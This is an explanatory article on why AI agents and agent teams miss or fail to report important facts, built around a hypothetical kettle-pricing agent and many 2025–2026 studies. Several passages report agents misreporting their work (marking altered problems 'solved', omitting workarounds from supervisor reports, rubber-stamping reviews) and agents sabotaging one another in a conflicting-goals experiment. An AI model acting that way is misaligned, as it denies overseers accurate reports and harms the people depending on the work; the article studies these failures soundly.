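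All seven models are out of date, and newer ones do better on a related test. In Yang and Wang's study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, even though they were not warned that a problem might be flawed. Claude Opus 4.8, which did best in Shin's test, rejected only 7, although it mentioned the flaw in another 8. A model that insists on reporting a medical emergency may therefore still accept a measurement that contradicts the rest of an engineering problem. The flaws in Yang and Wang's study were part of the assigned problems, so they should be easier to notice than outside facts.

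Coding agents face a situation closer to the kettle agent's. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the company Surge AI with 60 software tasks written by senior engineers. Many requests leave out a risk that a good engineer would raise. For example, an agent might update a database correctly but delete customers' records along the way. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2% of its attempts in November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra passed 31.1%.

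An attempt passes only if it meets every important criterion, including working code, so these pass rates don't measure how often agents notice hazards. The engineers also built each task around a point where a leading model had failed. Some tasks reward doing only what is needed, so an agent can't do well just by adding warnings and extra work to everything.

### Facts that models notice but don't report

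A model can identify a problem while reasoning and then leave it out of its answer. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave six models 654 pictures with instructions that looked reasonable but had a hidden problem. One instruction was to turn off the computer and put it away, but the desk had several computers on it. OpenAI's o3 pointed out the problem in 31% of cases and GPT-4o in 35%. When the researchers asked directly, for example whether the scene contained several things the instruction could mean, o3 answered correctly in 83% of cases and GPT-4o in 65%.

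The gap between 31% and 83% is weaker evidence than it looks that o3 detected the problems without reporting them. The direct questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half of them right. Every picture also had a problem, so the correct answer never changed within each of the four types of problem. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL, answered 96% of the questions about missing objects correctly but only 3% of those about contradictions. The correct answer was always no for missing objects and always yes for contradictions, so the model may have answered no to nearly everything. Including pictures without problems would have shown whether it did.

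In a more convincing experiment from the same study, Yan and colleagues told the models to write their reasoning and their final answer separately, and scored each part. GPT-4o identified the problem in its reasoning in 40.9% of cases, but in its final answer in only 17.7%. The gap was smaller for o3, at about 15 percentage points, and close to zero for the four open models, which mostly hadn't identified the problem at all.

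When the researchers required the models to ask a clarifying question before answering, over 94% of the questions from o3 and GPT-4o were about the hidden problem. o3 asked a question in only 14% of cases when it was free to choose. The test included no problem-free pictures, however, so it can't show how many pointless questions the requirement would produce in ordinary use.

Newer models still do something similar. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 each answered Yang and Wang's 30 impossible problems, and 12 of their 90 answers failed to reject the problem. All 12 mentioned the flaw, but in 11 the model corrected the problem, solved the corrected version and marked the original as "solved". A program that read only the status would miss the warning, though a person reading the whole answer could find it.

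The wording of the status also matters. Yang and Wang retested four models after replacing the "cannot solve" option with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain any defect. Three of the models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three solved fewer valid ones.

An agent has more to leave out when a job is long. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares how well the same questions about a task can be answered from the agent's reports to its supervisor and from the full record of its work. For facts that AI judges considered useful to a supervisor, the reports did about 35 percentage points worse. A supervisor who doesn't know that a failed attempt or a workaround happened won't know to ask the agent about it.

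### Difficulty combining two facts

A model may also process both facts but fail to combine them. *MixRea* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,246 multiple-choice questions about short stories. Each question explicitly states one assumption, while the story contains a hint about something else. The correct option combines the consequences of both. One wrong option gets the stated assumption right but pairs it with an unrelated event, so a model that overlooks the hint may choose it.

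The 21 models answered between 27% and 68% of the questions correctly. They handled the stated assumption correctly in 82% to 93% of cases and the hint in 55% to 77%. By the researchers' measure, they ignored the hint altogether in 9% to 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, answering 67.9% of individual questions correctly, but it got every question right for only 42.8% of the stories. A lower figure is expected for whole stories because each had about three questions. A model that independently got each question right 68% of the time would get all three right only about 31% of the time.

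Cai and colleagues describe their results as inattentional blindness, but one of their controls suggests this is only part of the explanation. When they stated both facts openly, the models still did much worse than on questions about one fact. Overlooking a fact can't explain that drop, so at least some of the difficulty lies in combining two facts. The models did even worse when the second fact was only hinted at. The instruction told the models to consider the whole story, so MixRea doesn't measure the effect of a narrow request.

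A line about falling incomes in the kettle agent's report isn't enough to show that the agent understood what was happening that month. The agent also has to connect incomes with sales and adjust the price accordingly.

### Whether the fact changes the decision

The owner can test whether incomes affect the agent's decision by giving it two versions of the same records that differ only in whether incomes are falling or steady. The two versions should call for different prices. If the agent sets the same price for both over several runs, incomes had no weight in its decision, even if its report mentions them. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) describes models that accurately record a defect in their own words and then approve the work as sound.

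Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, gave agents an obviously useful outside fact, the complete solution to their task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, a set of everyday jobs such as managing email, they saw a description of a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of runs but used the command in fewer than 7%. Some agents may have left the solution alone because using it looked like cheating, so these results may overstate how often agents ignore ordinary useful facts.

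In some settings, more reasoning made agents more likely to use a solution they had found. After coming across a Terminal-Bench solution, gpt-oss-120b used it 18% of the time with little reasoning and 46% with a lot. On AppWorld it almost never used the solution at any reasoning level. On another set of coding tasks, adding a dedicated file-editing tool helped agents complete more tasks but made them less likely to use a solution they had found, perhaps because they went straight to editing.

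Engländer and colleagues also compared two copies of one model, one trained on AppWorld tasks and the other on a broader range of command-line work. This is one of the few direct tests of specialised training. On AppWorld, the specialised copy completed more tasks on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) and saw the solution command more often (98.4% against 90.8%), but it used the command in only 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the other copy. This difference fits the claim that specialising reduces the use of outside information, but it is small, and both copies ignored the command nearly all the time.

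Training can remove almost all of a fact's influence on a model's behaviour. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested the robot-control model OpenVLA-OFT in simulated scenes. In one set of scenes, the arrangement of objects had always identified the task during training, so the written instruction added no information. When they changed the instruction, the robot carried out the old task in at least 97% of trials and the new one in at most 1%. In scenes where only the instruction could identify the task, the robot followed the new instruction in 97% of trials.

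A second robot model, π<sub>0.5</sub>, followed the new instruction in 28% of trials in the first kind of scene, so the result depends on how developers train the model. A kettle agent trained only on calm years may run the same risk.

### Whether bigger models and more reasoning solve the problem

If models were sensitive to how a task is framed because they lacked mental resources, larger models and models that reason for longer should be less sensitive. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested this with 12 models and about 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Before each choice, a sentence framed the purchase as a pleasure or as a practical matter. For example, the buyer was browsing either a page of staff picks or a list sorted by price.

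All 12 models chose the expensive product more often when the purchase sounded like a pleasure, and on average they were more than twice as likely to choose it. Larger models weren't reliably less sensitive to this effect. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smallest, but the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive on average than the largest Qwen 3 model. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reduce the effect in the four Qwen models, and it increased the effect in two of them.

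Responding to the framing may be reasonable, since someone who sorts a page by price probably wants to save money, and a more capable model may be better at inferring that. These results therefore don't show that large models make worse choices. They suggest that the framing effect isn't caused by too small a model or too little reasoning time, which agrees with Shin's results on added questions.

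In another experiment, more relevant to specialised agents, Sun and colleagues showed models eight example purchases before a choice that had no framing of its own. The models chose the expensive product 49% of the time when all eight examples were practical and 74% of the time when all eight were for pleasure. A kettle agent with a long run of pricing decisions in its context window might likewise treat the next fall in sales as another pricing problem. Nobody seems to have tested this, but an owner could, by giving the agent the same month's data with and without its earlier decisions.

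### Telling the causes apart

Comparing an open instruction with a narrow one shows whether the instruction affects what the agent reports, but not whether an unreported fact influenced the decision. To find out why the kettle agent left out incomes, the owner should first check the log to see whether the income line reached the context window. The owner can then ask the agent directly what the records show about incomes, and after that change the income line and compare the prices.

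Each result in the table assumes that the agent passed the false-alarm check, and that the fact really should change the decision.

| What the owner finds | What it suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fact never reached the context window | The fact was absent | A kettle agent with no connection to income figures |
| The fact is in the window, but the agent gets it wrong when asked directly | The agent didn't retrieve it | BlockSearch, when it had to search 10,000 documents |
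| The agent answers the direct question and its decision changes with the fact, but its report leaves the fact out | The agent used the fact and didn't report it | A coding agent that works around a failure and doesn't tell its supervisor, the kind of gap that *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* measures |
| The agent answers the direct question, but its decision stays the same when the fact changes | The agent gave the fact no weight | The closest case is the robot model that Xie and Alanwar tested, which kept doing the old task after the instruction changed |

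## Testing teams of agents that each see only a part

A team of agents can miss a fact that one member has read and understood if that member never tells the others. Social psychologists measure this in people with a group task called a hidden profile, and AI researchers now give the same kind of task to language models.

### A hidden profile in a kettle shop

Suppose three agents must choose between cutting the kettle's price (option A) and cancelling next month's order (option B). All three know that kettle sales fell by a fifth and that a rival now sells a similar kettle for less. Both facts favour A. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't, and these facts favour B. The pricing agent knows that a small price cut last week had no effect on sales. The stock agent knows that toasters and irons are selling badly too. The customer-service agent knows that more people are asking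 to pay in instalments.

If every fact counts equally, each agent has two facts for A and one for B, so they would all choose A in an immediate vote. Together they have two facts for A and three for B, so B is the right choice.

Discussion may not correct the mistake, because any of the three agents can mention a shared fact but only one can mention each private fact. Suppose each agent has a 40% chance of mentioning each fact it knows. A shared fact then has a 78% chance of coming up (1 − 0.6<sup>3</sup>), and a private fact has a 40% chance. A majority will prefer B only if all three private facts come up, which happens 6.4% of the time (0.4<sup>3</sup>).

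Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile in a 1985 study of human groups. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a later meta-analysis of such studies, which found that groups talked much more about facts everyone knew than about private ones, and chose correctly less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

### What groups of models fail to do

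In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profile tasks. They wrote three tasks, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own facts.

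The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Agents that each had only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%. On three of the tasks, 38.5% of people and 23.3% of GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly after discussion, although GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had every fact.

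Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well it did in a group. Larger groups tended to do worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three GPT-4.1 agents, but by only 0.6 points in groups of seven. Part of this decline may be due to the tasks, which differed between group sizes and numbered only five for the largest groups. Accuracy was highest after 15 rounds of discussion and lower after 20.

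To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues changed how agents communicated on 18 of the tasks. The table shows how often agents then chose correctly.

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises the discussion after every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents share one or two facts and an objection to the leading option, then weigh the evidence and vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
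| Every agent discloses all its facts in its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Nearly all agents chose correctly once everyone had disclosed everything, so they could update their views when they heard new facts. They failed mainly at sharing facts and asking for them. Full disclosure can't distinguish between these two failures, because it leaves nothing to ask about, but the transcripts contain signs of both. Weaker models agreed on the leading option before the private facts came out, while Gemini-2.5-Pro agents noticed when a fact was new to them and asked for more. Gemini-2.5-Flash also had some trouble using facts it had heard, since summaries of facts already in the discussion raised its accuracy by 54 points.

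Telling agents to share all their information was less effective, and GPT-4.1 agents given this instruction reached only 46.7% on three tasks. The standard instructions told agents to reply in one or two sentences, which may have discouraged sharing. However, each agent in the generated tasks had only one private fact, which would fit in a sentence.

The 18 tasks also seem unusually hard. With ordinary discussion, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 17.3% on them and 55.0% on all 65 tasks, so the gains in the table are probably larger than they would be across the full set.

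At least one newer model does much better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments. A majority chose correctly in about 85% of runs with Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic concludes that groups do better as models become more intelligent. Li and colleagues found no reliable connection, but groups may do well only with the strongest models.

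### Managing the discussion

Consilience, the system that Babu and colleagues developed, manages a group's discussion without taking part in it. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The system then estimates how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message added anything new, and whether the group is agreeing too early. It uses these estimates to choose one of four interventions:

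- challenge the leading option;
- ask an agent to explain its disagreement;
- ask for a new fact;
- bring in an agent that has said little.

For the first two, it calls on the agent that disagrees most with the group. For the others, it calls on the agent that has spoken least.

Across 12 models, groups using Consilience's best controller made the right decision in 83% of HiddenBench tasks, compared with 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order. The 83% was also 13 points higher than the average for agents that had every fact but didn't discuss them. Three small Qwen models account for nearly two thirds of that advantage. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a much stronger model, was already right 95.4% of the time with all the facts and reached 100% with Consilience. Careful sharing therefore seems to help most when a model often decides wrongly even with all the facts.

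The comparison may not be quite fair, because the tasks may have differed. For most models, the published percentages are consistent with 45 scored tasks for Consilience, but with 65 tasks, run three times each, for the other methods. Consilience also comes with a statistical guarantee, but this covers only how good each intervention is by the system's own measure of the discussion, not whether the answer is correct. In Babu and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell most when they removed the intervention that brings in quiet agents, which fits the finding that groups fail because members don't share what only they know.

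A group that gives more weight to facts reported by only one member becomes easier to mislead with a false one. Anthropic tested this risk with an agent that chose routes using reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Telling agents to trust one another more would probably help with hidden profiles but make the agents easier to mislead.

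### Conflicting goals

Groups can also fail when no important fact is missing, because their members have different goals or nobody is responsible for the overall result. Only failures caused by missing information fit the claim that specialised agents go wrong because each sees too little.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and used up to five models. The teams did worse than the coordinator in every setting, but the reasons differed between settings.

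In one setting, users placed a shared food order or booked a trip together, and one of them had a specific request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. Late information seems to have been an important cause. In 94% to 99% of completed team runs, someone sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the message reached that agent's context window in time in only 47% to 67% of runs. When the researchers reran failed cases with Claude Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded with no changes, and 73.1% succeeded when they blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

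In another setting, researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs, and each researcher's agent knew only how important that researcher's jobs were. With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value and the team achieved 30%, even though the team's agents could message one another. When a lead agent was added and told to maximise the total value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator. The lead provided both a common goal and an agent to pursue it, so this result can't show which of the two had been missing.

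In a related setting that provides a clearer test, four users each wanted a software change approved before a deadline, and there wasn't time for all of them. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the possible value, compared with 92% for the coordinator. When the researchers told every agent the release manager's order of priority, Opus 5 teams did about as well without a lead as with one, so a shared ranking mattered more in this setting than having a lead.

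In experiments on an extreme case of conflicting goals, Anthropic instructed three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. None of them knew about the others at first. All the models tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work. In 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed to a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Knowing one another's instructions from the start might have prevented the hostility, but the goals would still have conflicted because the program could end up in only one language.

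### Unassigned responsibility

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had either one agent or a team build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager and eight coders, who each wrote one part of the program. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept in order to save money.

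Programs built by teams usually caught a smaller share of cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two other models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An owner therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the strength of the model or from results on a single task.

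Missing information doesn't explain the sepsis results well. The agents knew both goals, and any coder could have discovered the missed cases by running the finished program on the patient records in their shared folder. In teams, agents were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix the problem. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, after the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else.

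These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task they account for only 16%, and that result isn't statistically significant. Even the sepsis result doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed the behaviours without controlling them.

The effects of changing the team are better evidence, because the researchers controlled those changes. In one version, the manager appointed one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The share of sepsis cases caught rose by 26 points on average, enough to close the gap. On the news task, the same change helped by only 1.5 points. The most reliable change combined a safety lead with a written statement of the safety requirements, and it closed about two thirds of the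 gap on the news task. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help on either task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

A clinic in Paliskara and colleagues' study shows that ownership and information can both matter. Agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar by moving routine appointments. In the harder scenarios, the facts about each patient arrived over several calls. Opus 5 teams succeeded with 70% of patients, and the coordinator with 85%. In 80% of the cases where an Opus 5 team failed to book a patient in time, at least one agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end. For Sonnet 5 the figure was only 47%, so missing information explains more of its failures.

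With Opus 5, the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when the researchers gave every agent stricter instructions. They told agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on what they heard from any caller, and finish the booking before ending the call. The coordinator scored 84.3% without those instructions, so these results don't show that a team is better than a coordinator with equally good instructions.

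The kettle shop's owner can separate the three causes by changing one thing at a time. The owner first gives every agent all the facts. If the team then chooses correctly, the cause was missing information. If the team still fails, the owner can score all the agents on the shop's total profit instead of their own departments' results. An improvement would point to conflicting goals. If that doesn't help either, the owner can make one agent responsible for checking the final decision.

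### The agent that combines the results

In most teams, one agent has to turn the specialists' messages into a decision, and those messages can be accurate but useless. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of one agent that knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered and another that knows which type arrived. If each reports only how likely the order is to be correct, both rightly say 50%, and the deciding agent learns nothing. It could tell whether the order was correct if they reported the types instead.

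In a fuller version of this task, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the facts gave it in all 60. But when three sensors independently measured the state of the same machine, Chu and Shen could combine the agents' probabilities into exactly the right overall probability. A specialist can therefore send just its conclusion if its evidence can be interpreted on its own, but not if interpreting it depends on what another specialist knows.

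Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use a standard result from information theory to make a more general point. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the agents have read, and M the messages they send. If I(Y; C) is the number of bits that C reveals about Y, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

because the messages come from what the agents read and can't add anything about the answer. In the connector example, the two types reveal one bit and the two reports of 50% reveal none. An ideal single agent that reads everything should therefore do at least as well as a team.

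In experiments with four models, a single agent did about as well as the best team design, or better, on questions that required linking several facts. The single agent and the teams had equal budgets of reasoning tokens, and the result held at every budget except the smallest, which was too low for useful reasoning. But the theory assumes that the single agent makes full use of everything it reads. Real models often don't when the text is long, and Tran and Kiela accept that a team can then do better.

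Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, express this trade-off as a condition. Passing on a summary helps when

context removed > β × relevant information lost

where β is larger for more capable models. A strong model can find what it needs in a cluttered context, so it gains less from a shorter one and suffers more when something is missing. In 18 comparisons, teams consistently helped when the summaries kept nearly everything the next agent needed. The gains shrank or turned into losses when the summaries left out relevant information, especially with stronger models. The small Qwen models' large gains from Consilience are consistent with this.

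A team of agents can reach a correct decision without having kept all the important facts. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided reliable medical facts among several agents and compared the team with a system that had all the facts. The quality of the team's shared record was about 34% lower, but its accuracy on the current question was only 7% to 12% lower.

Dividing the work reduces how much each agent has to read. If ten specialists each read 100,000 tokens and send 500 to a combining agent, that agent reads 5,000 tokens instead of a million. But each specialist has to judge what matters without seeing the others' material, and the combining agent has to fit their reports together. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) argues that teams typically fail because the coordinating agent loses its overall grasp of the task, not because the agents lack good enough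 tools.

Dividing the material therefore helps when each specialist can recognise the important facts in its own share. When a fact matters only in combination with others, as in a hidden profile, the team is limited largely by the combining agent and the messages it receives. Full disclosure worked in HiddenBench because each agent had only a few facts. If the ten specialists disclosed everything, the combining agent would again have a million tokens to read.

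Asking questions is often a better solution. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, an agent needed an entry from another agent's table, and messages could contain only 64 tokens. The team answered all 100 questions correctly when the first agent asked for the entry, but only 74 when the second agent sent as much of the table as would fit. However, the first agent knew what to ask for, and the kettle shop's combining agent might not.

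## Choosing a remedy and counting its cost

A remedy for one cause of neglect often does nothing for another. Telling the kettle agent to report everything important won't help if it receives no income figures. Supplying those figures won't help either if the agent's objective gives them no weight. Most remedies also use tokens, money or somebody's time, so an owner should find the cause before choosing one.

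### A wider instruction or a second reviewer

If the agent can identify a fact but leaves it out of its report, the cheapest remedy is a broader instruction, such as "set the price, then list anything else in these records that I should know". The owner could also switch to a model that reports dangers without being asked, as Claude Opus 4.8 did with the radiology texts. A more expensive option is to have a second model review the first one's work under an open-ended instruction.

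Shin tried this on 24 of the radiology texts. GPT-4o mini wrote a report on the nodule in each text, and none of its reports mentioned the dangerous finding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report and the original text, and had to flag any critical finding the report had left out. It flagged the dangerous finding in all 24 cases.

A reviewer that raised an alert every time would also score 100%, so Shin repeated the review on 24 matching texts with no dangerous finding. The reviewer raised false alerts on three of them (about 12%), but didn't invent an emergency in any. In one, it disputed how the report had classified and followed up the nodule, and in the other two it noted that the report hadn't mentioned something absent or unchanged.

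Even at this rate, most alerts can be false. Suppose a hospital puts 1,000 reports through the system and 2% contain a hazard. The reviewer finds all 20 hazards but also raises false alerts on 12% of the other 980 reports, or about 118, so only about one alert in seven is real. If a doctor needs five minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes 11.5 hours, or about 35 minutes for every hazard found.

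The result depends heavily on how common hazards are:

| Cases with a hazard | Real alerts per 1,000 reports | False alerts per 1,000 reports | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 120 | 1 in 61 |
| 2% | 20 | 118 | 1 in 7 |
| 20% | 200 | 96 | 2 in 3 |

These figures assume that the first model would have reported none of the hazards and that Shin's two rates hold for real cases as well as invented ones. The rates are also uncertain because they come from so few texts. Finding 24 out of 24 is consistent with a true rate as low as 86%, which would mean missing about three of the 20 hazards. Three false alerts in 24 are consistent with a true rate from 3% to 32%, or between about 26 and 317 false alerts in the hospital example.

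Doctors who get so many false alerts may stop reading them carefully. At the same rate, a kettle agent that writes one report a month would produce only one or two false alerts a year, which its owner could easily tolerate. But the review would have to happen before the new price takes effect.

Shin didn't compare the reviewer with the simplest alternative, a longer instruction for GPT-4o mini. That model had reported nearly every dangerous finding when asked openly, so running it a second time might have worked as well as using a different model.

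The reviewer's instructions matter too. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a reviewer told only to check whether the output is good "will rubber-stamp" it. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes reviewers that run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success. Both guides recommend explicit criteria. These are hard to write for outside facts, because an owner who could list all the facts would give the list to the first agent. Shin's reviewer had a workable compromise, which was a criterion for importance that didn't name any particular finding. The kettle agent's reviewer could likewise look for any fact in the records that is missing from the report and would change the price by more than 5%.

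### Keeping a fact through a long job

When an agent's history has nearly filled its context window, the software that runs the agent usually asks a model to summarise the work so far and then replaces the history with the summary, a process engineers call compaction.

The summariser has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what will happen next, so a fall in incomes noted in a calm month may be missing from the summary by the time sales drop. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that errors in a summary can't be detected from the summary alone, so the agent can't tell that anything is missing.

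In a worked example from *Context engineering*, by Anthropic's Isabella He (2026), a research agent read eight documents on ageing in animals, about 329,000 tokens in all, and compaction reduced its history to a summary of about 2,800 tokens. The summary kept all three main facts that He checked for but none of the three obscure ones, such as a figure from an appendix table. The agent could have reopened the documents, but it ran two searches and finished without them. Isabella He chose the obscure facts because they seemed likely to be lost, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

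Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured the effect of compressing an agent's history on 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped each task partway through, had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from the summary. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across 12 summarising models, and 68.5% with the best of them, Claude Opus 5. It was allowed no more steps than the original successful run had taken, so some failures may have been slow solutions that ran out of steps.

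Compaction disrupted programming tasks less than searches for information. When compaction came three quarters of the way through, the agent finished 86.1% of the programming tasks and 34.6% of the searches. Progress on a programming task is mostly saved in files, while the evidence from a search may exist only in the history. When the agent continued from the files saved at that stage, with no history or summary, it finished 71.9% of the programming tasks, compared with 15.6% when it started again with the same number of steps.

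Compaction can cause misjudgement as well as neglect, because a summary can present a guess as a settled conclusion. Chen and colleagues found this error in 57% of the failed runs that ended too early and 46% of those that ran out of steps. In the kettle agent's summary, "the price may be too high" could become "the price is too high".

Good results on long tasks don't prove that the summaries are complete. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that compacting earlier or later made little difference to the scores of two models with million-token windows. But one set of tasks came with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two, although the researchers had asked for summaries that kept constraints.

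The same study examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An instruction to report anything important is about how to work, so compaction may remove it after an owner has added it to prevent neglect.

The simplest protection is to keep such instructions, and a short list of outside facts, in a part of the context window that compaction leaves unchanged. A line about household income takes perhaps 30 tokens, so keeping it uses very little space. Choosing which lines to keep is harder. For the rest, Anthropic advises developers to start with summary instructions that capture every relevant detail, and then to cut what proves unnecessary.

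Developers can also save space by deleting material that the agent can get back. Tool-result clearing removes the bulky output of old searches and file reads but keeps a record of each request, so the agent can repeat it. In one demonstration by He, clearing two of three documents cut the history from about 129,000 tokens to 43,000. For the kettle agent, old sales records are good to clear because they remain in the shop's database.

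The agent can also write notes to a file and read them later. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* describes a setting in the institute's testing software that warns a model to save notes before compaction begins. Notes depend on the agent's judgement just as summaries do, but the owner can guide that judgement by requiring a heading such as "conditions outside the shop".

With retrieval, the agent keeps only file names or links in its context window and opens them when it needs them. A file name such as "household income, June" can remind the agent that the figure exists. Retrieval is slower than having the text in the window, and it fails if the agent never looks. Salle and colleagues saved agents' full histories to disk and told the agents where to find the file, but this didn't improve their scores.

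### Sharing facts or using one agent

A subagent's report is also a summary. According to Anthropic, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and often returns only 1,000 to 2,000. The owner can ask every subagent to add a line about anything important outside its question, which reduces the risk that the summary omits it.

When a subagent reports an unexpected fact, the lead agent still has to recognise which other subagent needs it. For teams whose members need one another's findings, Anthropic recommends shared state, a file or database that all the agents can read and write. The kettle shop's stock agent could record there that toasters are selling badly, and the pricing agent could read this without waiting for the lead. However, agents may duplicate work or keep responding to one another's entries without making progress, so the owner needs a rule for when they should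 stop. A false entry can also mislead every agent that reads it.

The owner could instead give all the facts to a single agent. Anthropic estimates from its own testing that teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks, because the agents need copies of the same material, send messages to coordinate, and summarise their results for one another. If one agent could run the kettle shop on 20,000 tokens a day, a team would use 60,000 to 200,000. A single agent with a reviewer that reads the same records would use roughly 40,000, so it may use fewer tokens than a team.

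A team of agents can use more tokens and still cost less if cheaper models do most of the work. The Decoder reports a test in which Claude Fable 5 planned difficult web searches and delegated them to the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5. The team scored 96% as high as Fable 5 alone, at 46% of the cost. According to claudefa.st, the team cost $18.53 per problem instead of $40.56, on problems that each required reading about 31 million tokens. On easier problems that required about 0.37 million tokens, the team did worse than Fable 5 alone. The kettle shop's daily records contain far fewer tokens than even those easier problems required.

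Anthropic advises starting with one agent and adding others only for a specific reason. Good reasons include searches that can run independently, a subtask that produces a lot of irrelevant text, and a set of tools so large that the agent picks the wrong ones. Work should stay with one agent when its parts need the same information or constant communication. Anthropic has seen companies spend months building elaborate teams of agents, then get equivalent results by improving one agent's instructions. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* also advises against subagents for small tasks, edits to the same file, and steps that each need the full output of the one before.

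The two guides disagree about dividing work by stage. *Building multi-agent systems* warns against having different agents plan, implement and test one feature, because each handoff loses information. The Claude Code guide recommends separate subagents for designing, implementing and testing when the handoffs are clear. An owner can decide for a particular job by running it both ways and checking whether a fact known at the design stage still affects the tests.

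Claude briefs' *Agent Decomposition* (2026) describes a workshop in which an Anthropic engineer simplified an inventory assistant that had a 400-line prompt, too many tools and several subagents whose work was hard to inspect. The engineer moved most of this into one agent with modular instructions and kept a single subagent for work that still needed isolation. The kettle shop could be organised similarly. Pricing, stock and customer service all affect the choice between cutting the price and cancelling an order, so one agent should probably handle all three. It could still send a subagent to search ten thousand customer reviews.

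### Changing the objective

Suppose a price cut would raise weekly kettle profit by $240 but cause ten hours of warehouse overtime at $30 an hour. The company would lose $60 overall, but an agent that maximises kettle profit would still cut the price. It would have no reason to decide differently even if a reviewer pointed out the overtime or the agent mentioned it in its own report. Subtracting $30 from the agent's score for each hour of overtime would give it a reason not to cut the price.

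Someone then has to measure the overtime, and the charge covers only that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results suggest that the agent may cut back on something the objective still omits, such as packaging quality. The owner therefore has to keep revising the objective.

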